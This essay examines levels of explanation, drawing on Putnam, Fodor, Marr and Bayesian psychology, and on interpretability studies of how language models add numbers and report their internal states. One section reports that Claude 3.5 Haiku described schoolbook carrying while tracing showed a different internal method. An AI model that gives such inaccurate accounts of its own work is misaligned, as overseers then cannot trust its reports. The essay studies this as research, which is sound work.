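Zhong and colleagues apply the same-steps standard when they distinguish clock from pizza by the operations each needs, multiplication for the clock and absolute values for the pizza. But their tests for classifying networks measure scores and how those scores respond to changes in the input. In an appendix, they say they define a pizza by its pattern of scores rather than by the circuit that produces it, because any network that adds its inputs symmetrically before a non-linear step will have a factor that depends on the distance between them. By this definition, the pizza is a family of circuits that seems to include the network He and colleagues describe.

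McCracken and colleagues use a coarser version of the same standard. They compare circuits by whether they pick frequencies, respond to approximate cosets and combine the responses. They disregard how a circuit computes those responses. They also rely on a shared pattern of resource use, the slow growth in the number of frequencies. In a later paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues appeal to similar intermediate states, but judge them mostly by their shape rather than by the effects of changing them.

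We can therefore use one theory to predict how many frequencies either type of transformer will need for a larger modulus. But to predict which sums will fail after we remove all but one circle, we need to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

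## Does the functional description explain more than the implementation?

A researcher can predict roughly how many frequencies an adding network will use without knowing whether it runs the clock or the pizza algorithm. Some philosophers go further and argue that leaving out physical details can improve an explanation, even for someone who knows all the details.

### Pegs, payments and pigeons

The best-known example comes from Putnam's 1975 essay on the autonomy of mental life, *Philosophy and our mental life*. A rigid board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A rigid cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could calculate this from the positions and velocities of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought the calculation would be a terrible explanation, if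 it was one at all. The good explanation is that both objects are rigid, that the peg is narrower than the square hole, and that its diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round one. This explanation covers wooden and steel pegs alike, while the calculation covers only one peg and doesn't distinguish the facts that matter from the rest.

Elliott Sober later objected that the calculation is still an explanation. In his view, one person may reasonably want an account that covers many pegs, and another may want a full account of this one.

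Fodor's "Special Sciences" extended the idea to whole sciences. Reducing economics to physics would require a physical kind to match each kind that an economic law mentions. Coins, banknotes and bank records have nothing physical in common, so the physical match for money would be a very long list, and Fodor denied that physics has laws about such lists. He accepted that every payment is a physical event. He also expected the laws of economics or psychology to have exceptions that lower-level sciences would explain. For example, the law "this device adds" has an exception when the battery is flat, and the explanation is chemical.

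In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a principle of proportionality for choosing among causes, under which a cause should include whatever made a difference to the effect and omit detail that made none. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle, the proportional cause is that the triangle was red. Citing its scarlet colour is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Citing only the fact that it was coloured is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a green triangle.

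For the clock-face adders, the level of description that proportionality selects depends on the effect being explained. To explain why a counting device printed 2 for 9 plus 5, we don't need to know whether it is made of cogs or electronics. To explain why it took five ticks instead of one, we need to know that it counts. To explain why it jammed on a cold morning, we need to know about the metal. Proportionality therefore excludes needless detail, but it favours the functional description only for effects that are the same however the system works.

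The principle also needs a limit on what counts as a cause. Suppose tickling the pigeon under the chin would also have made it peck. The explanation "the triangle was red or someone tickled the pigeon" then omits even more detail, but nobody would prefer it.

Putnam's example gives Marr's top level less support than it may seem to. Rigidity and width are coarse descriptions of the peg's physical properties, unrelated to what the peg is for. The example therefore supports explaining a system by its algorithm rather than a list of its particles as much as it supports explaining it by its purpose. A bare input-output mapping may not explain anything. If "it adds modulo 12" only means that the device gives those 144 answers, the description just restates the fact that the device prints 2 for 9 plus 5. The description begins to explain that fact when we add that someone built the device to tell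 the hour and rejected designs that gave other answers.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In these examples, anyone can see which details to omit. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, investigated a case where researchers have every detail and must use their methods to find which ones matter. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, which includes 3,510 switching transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this wiring to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

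They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience:

- They grouped transistors by their pattern of connections, as neuroscientists do to find types of cell. The method found several types, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor.
- They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting it.
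- They looked for transistors that switched on together. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, yet a model that treated transistors as independent failed badly for larger groups.
- They averaged activity over regions of the chip and found rhythms that looked much like those of a brain. These were by-products of the computation.
- They tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. This correctly suggested that the registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
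- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

They also disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. They forced each one to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
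|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits. A fault can stop one game but not another if only the first needs a particular operation before its first frame. Testing another game, or a later stage of the same one, might give a different set of transistors.

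They wanted the kind of account that electrical engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds the contents of two registers. That unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

The chip's wiring diagram is enough to predict every voltage and every frame, which is why the simulation works, but it doesn't divide the chip into parts or show what each part contributes. A description of the games alone wouldn't do this either, because someone could know everything about how Donkey Kong plays without suspecting that the chip has registers. An account of the parts and their contributions belongs at a level between the wiring and the games.

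The study does support starting with a hypothesis about function. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that lesions would be much more informative if the experimenter controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Someone who suspects that a group of transistors adds can feed it two numbers and look for their sum, which is a more specific test than checking whether a game still starts after a lesion.

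One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. The chip has a single type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, whereas a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, works largely in parallel and is noisy. A small team designed the chip over a few years, while the brain evolved. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences call for caution, but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. They add that brains also have interacting modules and rhythms, which may mislead researchers in the same way.

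Their reply does not fully answer a more specific version of the objection. The chip is general-purpose, and each game's instructions are stored on a separate cartridge. Lesioning could not have found a transistor devoted to Donkey Kong, because the chip has none. In a brain or a trained neural network, the connections store what the system has learned, so a lesion might reveal more. The study shows that these methods can produce convincing but misleading results, but not how often they do so in brains.

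### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

Starting from function is useful only if claims about function can turn out to be wrong. Critics of Bayesian psychology, which grew partly out of Anderson's rational analysis, doubt that its claims about function can be proved wrong. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) criticise attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. They compare this research to behaviourism, which also left out what happens inside the head.

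Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that Bayesian models have too many adjustable parts. A theorist can change the prior (how probable a hypothesis is before the evidence), the likelihood (how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true) or the utilities (how good or bad each outcome would be). If people's behaviour doesn't match the optimal answer, the theorist may be able to find other assumptions that make it optimal.

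One of their examples can illustrate the problem. Suppose 0.5 per cent of a group of patients have cancer. A test detects 99.5 per cent of cancers and wrongly gives a positive result for 1 per cent of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, a patient who tests positive has a 33 per cent chance of having cancer. Bowers and Davis cite a study of a similar problem in which 95 out of 100 doctors instead gave roughly the test's detection rate, which here would be 99.5 per cent. That answer would be right if two-thirds of the patients had cancer, so a theorist could call the doctors optimal by assuming that they believe this.

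The remedy is to measure the belief separately, for example by asking the doctors how many of their patients have cancer. Otherwise, the optimal model may only redescribe the answers it is meant to explain. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* finds a related weakness in how researchers choose tasks and models. They can find optimality almost everywhere if they report only tasks that people do well and pick a new model for each.

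Bowers and Davis add that researchers seldom compare Bayesian models with simpler rules of thumb, which often predict much the same behaviour. An experiment described by Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, shows how hard such comparisons can be. Participants diagnosed virtual patients and learned from feedback which symptoms went with which disease. They could ask about one symptom at a time, and the experimenters encouraged them to ask about as few as possible. Cooper and two colleagues modelled them in three ways:

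- as Bayesians with low initial probabilities and a bias towards confirming their guesses
- as learners of associations that start out strongly negative, with some random noise
- as testers of hypotheses who gradually forget what they have seen

All three models reproduced the main results, but much of their success came from added assumptions about bias, noise and forgetting, which a functional description doesn't supply. Cooper and Peebles conclude that a functional theory on its own is hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any wrong prediction on such limits.

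### Starting from the algorithm

Cooper and Peebles don't recommend starting from the brain either. A single mental process may involve several brain regions, and one region may take part in several processes, so activity in a region does not show which process is under way. They discuss a project that used published brain scans to tell studies of attention from studies of planning and control. It was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They argue that even perfect accuracy would only show where in the brain something happens.

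They recommend working within a cognitive architecture and asking Marr's questions about each of its components. They point out that Marr analysed particular stages of vision rather than the whole organism. They also describe how brain evidence changed Anderson's ACT-R, which originally kept a person's goal and the current state of the problem in a single store. Brain scans suggested that changes in the two were linked to activity in different regions, so Anderson divided the store.

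Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, also starts at the middle level, the algorithm. An algorithm specifies internal states and processes, so a researcher can compare it with both brain activity and the optimal solution. Love calls this working from the inside out.

His main example concerns categories. In exemplar models, people store the individual members of a category, while in prototype models they store an average. Psychologists had argued for decades over which model better explains performance on Medin and Schaffer's task, whose results Anderson had fitted with a rational analysis. Both models fitted people's choices very well. In 2013 Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love compared brain activity during the task with each model's internal states. Changes in brain activity predicted changes in the exemplar model's states better than changes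 in the prototype model's.

Anderson said this kind of evidence could help when behaviour can't distinguish between two representations. It is weaker than an intervention, because the researchers observed the brain without changing it, and it only ranks the models they thought to compare. But a rational analysis could not have ranked them at all. Love quotes Anderson's 1991 view that "all mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same".

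Mechanist philosophers have a further reason to insist on the parts. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver argued that a good explanation should cover how a system behaves in unusual conditions and how it breaks down, as well as how it normally operates. For that we need its parts, their activities and their organisation. The table device and the clock have the same functional description, but a smudged table entry spoils one sum, while a slipped clock hand can spoil them all. Love reports a similar case in people. He and Todd Gureckis linked a learning model's ability to form new clusters of examples to a brain circuit that includes the medial temporal lobes. By reducing this ability in the model, they reproduced how some groups with impaired function perform, and the model later predicted effects of ageing.

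The microprocessor example shows that lesions don't explain much by themselves. We can know that a fault in one transistor stops Donkey Kong without knowing what the transistor does. To predict the effects of damage in general, we need to know both which part is damaged and what it does in the algorithm.

### The reply from Bayesian modellers

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that Bayesian modellers rarely set out to prove that people are optimal. The modellers work out the best solution to a problem and compare it with what people do. If the two match, people may behave that way because it is the best solution. Griffiths and colleagues call this a teleological explanation, which explains something by what it is for.

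They deny that people compute these solutions exactly. In smell, for example, people have hundreds of kinds of receptor and can recognise thousands of odours, and exact inference over so many variables would be intractable. But an ordinary memory process might approximate it. If people store examples of past events and recall those most similar to the present one, the stored examples can play the role of the prior and similarity the role of the likelihood, so the algorithm need not contain any probabilities.

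On falsifiability, they say that experiments can refute a particular model, but whether a framework such as Bayesian inference or connectionism survives depends on how useful its models are. They accept that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts but deny that they have more than other models, and say that Bayesians have to state their assumptions openly. For example, people recognise common words faster, and the effect follows the logarithm of a word's frequency. Some connectionist models build in a logarithm because it fits the data, whereas a Bayesian model derives the effect from the assumption that readers expect words in proportion to how often they occur.

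The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the problem is general. In practice, a model escapes the charge only if someone has measured its assumptions independently. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum did this in a 2006 study of people's predictions about everyday quantities, taking the priors from real data.

Griffiths and colleagues also return to Marr's comparison with bird flight. A physicist may explain flight by aerodynamics and a biologist by muscle and bone, and neither has to reject the other's account. In a footnote, they add that a correct account of the mechanism should fit the data better than a correct functional account, because only the mechanistic account can capture deviations that the mechanism causes. They still hold that the functional account explains why the behaviour exists.

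Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that, in practice, researchers take a successful Bayesian model as evidence of optimality too. They also said it is not always clear that the teleological explanation amounts to more than the claim that people are near optimal.

### Including the cost of computation

Resource-rational analysis tries to explain some of these deviations without giving up the functional approach. Anderson had already allowed for computational costs but wanted to assume as little as possible about them. On the newer approach, a theorist lists the algorithms that a system could run and looks for the one with the highest value of

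expected benefit of the result − expected cost of computing it

Suppose a driver's evidence gives a 70 per cent chance that the left-hand road is faster. With unlimited computation, she would always turn left and be right 70 per cent of the time. Now suppose she can't calculate this figure and can only imagine possible journeys, one at a time, with the left-hand road faster in 70 per cent of them. She imagines an odd number of journeys and takes the road that is faster in most of them.

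| Journeys imagined | Chance of choosing the faster road | Minus 2 points per journey | Minus 1 point per journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 51.0 | 58.0 |

If imagining each journey is as bad for her as losing two percentage points of accuracy, she should imagine only one. She will then turn right 30 per cent of the time, which would look irrational to someone who considered only accuracy. If imagining each journey is as bad as losing one point, she should imagine five.

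The old problem returns in this example because a theorist who can choose the penalty for computation can explain several patterns of behaviour as optimal. The penalty therefore has to come from independent evidence, such as how long each step takes. The list of available algorithms is also a claim about the mechanism. Cooper and Peebles welcome a version of the approach called computational rationality because it requires the theorist to specify a cognitive architecture as well as a task. In 2015 Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman placed their version between Marr's top two levels. It makes functional explanation more accurate by including facts about the algorithm and the hardware.

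Love doubts that limited capacity can explain most departures from the ideal. People sometimes do worse when they think harder, and individual differences on some decision tasks depend on how people approach the problem rather than how much they can process. He was criticising models that only reduce the number of samples, as in the driver example. A model that included more kinds of resource limits and more algorithms might do better, but building it would require even more knowledge of the mechanism.

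### Predicting a language model's errors from its training

Language models allow a clearer test, because researchers know what task they were trained on. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) adapts Anderson's method to them. Anderson's goal becomes the training task, which is predicting the next word. His environment becomes the training data, which is mostly text from the internet, and his computational limits become the network's architecture.

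McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model would make more errors when the right answer was an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter has been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving every letter back gives the answer, whether or not the sentence is probable. But a system trained to predict words may also favour probable sentences. Suppose its reading of the letters favours the correct sentence over a more familiar one by 10 to 1, but the familiar one is 50 times as probable in ordinary text. Combining the two favours the wrong sentence by 5 to 1.

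The results matched the prediction. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of tasks. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, it instead produced a fluent sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse.

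This is good evidence that a functional description can predict surprising errors without an account of the circuits. But the prediction depended on choosing the right function, since someone who described GPT-4 as a system for decoding ciphers would have had no reason to expect these errors. The prediction also gave only the direction of the effect, not the 13 per cent figure or the particular wrong sentence. McCoy and colleagues say that goals won't explain every property of a language model.

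In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on several of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The rarity of the task had less effect. When the answer was very probable, o1 was about as accurate on the rare shift of 12 as on the common shift of 13, but it was less accurate on the rare shift when the answer was less probable.

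The model o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens, or pieces of text, when reasoning about second letters, the rarer task. Token counts thus showed a difference that accuracy did not. Like the response times psychologists measure, they give evidence about the process that produces the answers rather than the mapping from inputs to outputs.

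McCoy and colleagues think these results fit their approach, because o1's training probably combined next-word prediction with practice at reasoning. But they had also allowed that the new training might make o1 less prone to such errors, so they could have credited the practice at reasoning if the errors had disappeared. Researchers who explain a system by two training goals need to specify in advance how much each will count, or their account will face the objection that Bowers and Davis raised against Bayesian models.

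They also suggest two possible sources of the remaining errors. The bias may arise as o1 writes out its reasoning, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. Both are consistent with the same training goals, so deciding between them requires evidence about what happens inside the model.

Later work on ciphers gives less direct evidence. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that o1 and other models often made mistakes with names when decoding messages. This might be because names are hard to predict from their context, but counting errors by type does not test that explanation. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for writing better instructions for a model. The method helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, perhaps because it told the model what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the training data explain why uncommon shifts were hard, but the model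 improved because it was given a missing step of the algorithm. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the scores don't describe current models.

### Which level answers which question?

| Question | Level that answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the system behave this way? | The functional description, if the behaviour serves its purpose; otherwise the algorithm or the parts | An adder prints 2 for 9 plus 5 because its maker wanted it to tell the hour |
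| What will it do on new inputs? | The functional description, as long as the system performs its function; the algorithm, for its errors and timing | Next-word prediction suggests that improbable sentences will cause more errors, but not which errors |
| What happens if a part is damaged? | The implementation and the algorithm together | One smudged entry spoils one sum if the device uses a table |
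| How can we change what it does? | The functional description, to choose a new goal for training or design; the algorithm and the parts, to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone | A repairer has to find the wrong entry before correcting it |

No single level of description is best for all four questions. A complete description of the parts is strongest on prediction, because it determines what the system will do on any input and after any damage. The microprocessor simulation shows that a person may have such a description and still understand little about the system. The functional description is often the better place to start, and it gives the better explanation when differences in mechanism would not have changed the result. The algorithm is still needed to explain how a damaged part leads to a wrong answer.

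## What does the choice of level change when interpreting a language model?

Researchers have published three accounts of how language models add two small numbers. In one, a model applies many unrelated rules of thumb. In another, it rotates points around circles. In the third, it finds the answer's rough size and last digit separately.

### Three accounts of 36 + 59

All three concern transformers, which process text as a series of tokens. Each token has a long list of activations that the layers update in turn. In each layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and then a block of units called an MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, the activations at the "=" sign determine a score for every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is normally the answer.

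Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in the MLPs. Many of the important ones responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 36 + 59, suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers in the nineties and another raises the scores of answers ending in 5. Only 95 gets a higher score from both. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

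Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model stores a number. They fitted its activations for a number a with

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. The cosines and sines place the number on four circles, and the first entry places it on a line. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix. On the circle of 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Together they make one full turn and 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of 100, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342, the position of 95. This is the clock algorithm from small networks, with a line added. In GPT-J, a model from 2021, attention copies both helices to the "=" sign, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into scores.

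Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for its MLPs, made of 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features affected which. When the model added 36 and 59, some features responded to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and led to "the sum is near 92". Others responded to the last digits 6 and 9 and led to "the sum ends in 5", and the two results together gave 95.

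### How much does each account explain?

| Account | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Hold everything outside the circuit at its average activation | In Llama3-8B, the circuit accounts for 96% of the right answer's normalised score |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Replace the inputs of the top 1% of neurons with fitted waves and hold the other neurons at their averages | In GPT-J, about 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
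| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exchange one last-digit feature for another | The last digit changes as predicted; no overall share |

The 96 per cent result shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the parts that matter, but those parts were still running their own computation. The 75 per cent result is a harder test of a description, because formulas replaced the neurons' inputs.

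To test the heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a rule, counting a match when the neuron and the rule picked out sufficiently similar sums. They then disabled all the neurons matched to a rule, one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums the rule covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other sums. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other rules that apply to each sum.

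Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a different sum, such as 12 + 59, and replaced its activations for 12 with the fitted helix for 36. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 points on average. Using the real activations for 36 raised it by 8.3 points, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This control matters because, with a flexible enough map, researchers can find almost any algorithm in a network.

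The feature experiment used a less obvious sum. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the year 1995, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it reveals only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

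### Which errors does each account predict?

The circles suggest that a wrong answer that is off by 10 should be harder to reject than one that is off by 1. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum, over the four circles, of the cosine of its angle from the right answer. The right answer, 95, then scores 4. The candidates 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they share its position on the circles of 2, 5 and 10 and are 36 degrees away on the circle of 100. But 94 and 96 score only 1.12.

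GPT-J's mistakes fit this. It got 19.5 per cent of sums wrong, and of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. A failure to carry might also make an answer 10 too low, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore place the fault in the conversion from helix to scores, where they also found a general bias towards smaller numbers.

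The bag of heuristics predicts less about particular mistakes. The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, not fewer as Nikankin and colleagues expected. Those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, which helps explain why the model failed but doesn't predict which wrong answer it gave.

The two-path account also allows errors of ten. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95. We therefore can't use GPT-J's errors to determine whether a model uses circles or two separate paths.

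### Are the accounts rivals?

The first two studies both examine GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain why the accounts differ. Some of the disagreement is about the level of detail. A neuron that responds to sums from 50 to 80 may also be following a wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 65. If the neuron switches on only when the wave is above 0.59, it responds to sums within 15 of the peak. The wave alone would also switch it on from 150 to 180, but a contribution from the line could prevent that. One researcher would describe the neuron using a range and another using a wave, and both could be right. Similarly, the circle of 10 gives the sum's last digit, while the circle of 100 and the line give its size, much as the two paths do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

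Researchers still disagree about whether the model represents the sum as one quantity that later layers use. To test this, a researcher could replace the helix for 95 with the helix for 72 at the "=" sign, after MLP 18. The answer should change to 72 if the later neurons all use the helix, but if many of them respond directly to 36 and 59, they will still push the output towards 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence for a shared quantity in GPT-J. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum preserved more of the model's behaviour than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

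They could not determine how the earlier MLPs build this helix. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but the MLPs might instead use a bag of heuristics. If so, GPT-J would use the clock algorithm at one level of detail and a collection of special cases at the next finer level.

The helix for the sum fits less well in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses modified algorithms. The accounts also cover different tasks. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations, whereas the helix did worse than a statistical summary of the same size at multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5.

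None of these descriptions explains why a model would store numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that circles tolerate imprecision. They fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right. On a line of a hundred numbers, a small error is enough to reach the next number, but neighbours on a circle of 10 are 36 degrees apart. Marr wanted explanations of this kind, which use the demands of a task to show why one representation suits it better than another.

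### Equal outputs, different consequences

Whether a system uses a bag of rules or a single procedure can matter when someone wants to change it. Suppose a clock-face adder has to give every answer an hour later for summer time. An adder that works by counting needs one extra step at the end, while one that looks up answers in a table needs 144 new entries. If a repairer misses an entry, the fault may go unnoticed for months.

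*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues that ordinary training towards a specific objective tends to give networks a similar weakness. Its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that the resulting representations tend to be both fractured, splitting a single idea into disconnected and often redundant pieces, and entangled, so that behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

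Kumar and colleagues tested small networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical outputs but differed internally. In the bred network for a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye, while in the trained network similar changes distorted the skull in ways that matched none of its parts.

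The comparison of bred and trained networks clearly shows that matching outputs don't guarantee matching organisation, but it is weak evidence about language models. The networks are tiny, each draws a single picture, and the bred ones are successes that people selected. Breeding and training also differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference in organisation. The claim that fractured networks will learn or create less well later is mostly an inference from these pictures.

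*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) counts fractured representations among those that give the same outputs in normal operation but respond differently to interventions, as left and right adders do.

The evidence from addition is mixed. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in journal citations, a table of astronomical measurements and a column of costs, so Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't learn that sum separately for each setting.

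### Asking the model how it added

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. But they traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, with one path for rough size and one for the last digit. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

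Anderson treated what people say while solving problems as good evidence for their algorithms. This case is a warning against using a model's explanations that way, but the parallel is not close. Anderson's protocols recorded people thinking aloud as they worked, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer after giving it. When a model writes out its steps before answering, the text becomes part of the computation, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

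In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found reports by later Claude models that did depend on internal states. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model named rugby instead. In another test, they inserted the direction for lightning while the model read a question about implanted thoughts, and the model reported lightning when it had to name the thought.

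They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In successively later layers, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the lens's list. If the model reported these values as its intermediate results, its protocol would be accurate at that level of detail, but it wouldn't show how the model added 4 and 17. The model might still use circles or a lookup table for that step.

Asking a model to report on its processing can also change that processing. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right length. While it did so, the lens showed no numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how long the lines were, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Exchanging the model's representations of numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but didn't change where it broke lines. The report was therefore based on an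 internal state that the line breaks didn't depend on.

### Is it a global workspace?

The title of that study makes a claim about functional organisation. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues say that a small part of a language model's internal state has a similar role. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

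They identify this part, which they call the J-space, from the effect of an internal state on later output. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at layer ℓ)

The matrix J<sub>ℓ</sub> measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the final activations, at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying the activations by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for each word. Each word therefore has a direction at each layer, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

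Several interventions support the claim that this small part has a special role:

- **Report.** Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Exchanging the inside parts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Exchanging the outside parts, at the same strength, did so in 5 per cent.
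- **Reasoning.** When the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", exchanging spider for ant changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, the inside parts redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials and the outside parts in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.
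- **Sharing.** Exchanging France for China changed the answers about capital, language and continent together. Across 192 trials with countries, animals, months and numbers, the exchange worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.
- **Selectivity.** With a Spanish passage, exchanging Spanish for French changed which language the model named and which famous author it chose, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

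If "workspace" only meant "whatever the lens picks out", it would be just another name for those directions. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so the method guarantees some link with reporting. The findings about reasoning and sharing are more informative, because a direction could affect the words a model produces without affecting its inferences.

The claim about selectivity is easier to make true by definition. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. On that definition, no experiment could show an automatic task depending on the J-space. Experiments can test the claim only if researchers use some other standard to decide which tasks are automatic before they intervene. It isn't always obvious which tasks should count. Suppressing the J-space barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions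 but badly reduced it on trivia questions, although both can rely on recalling facts.

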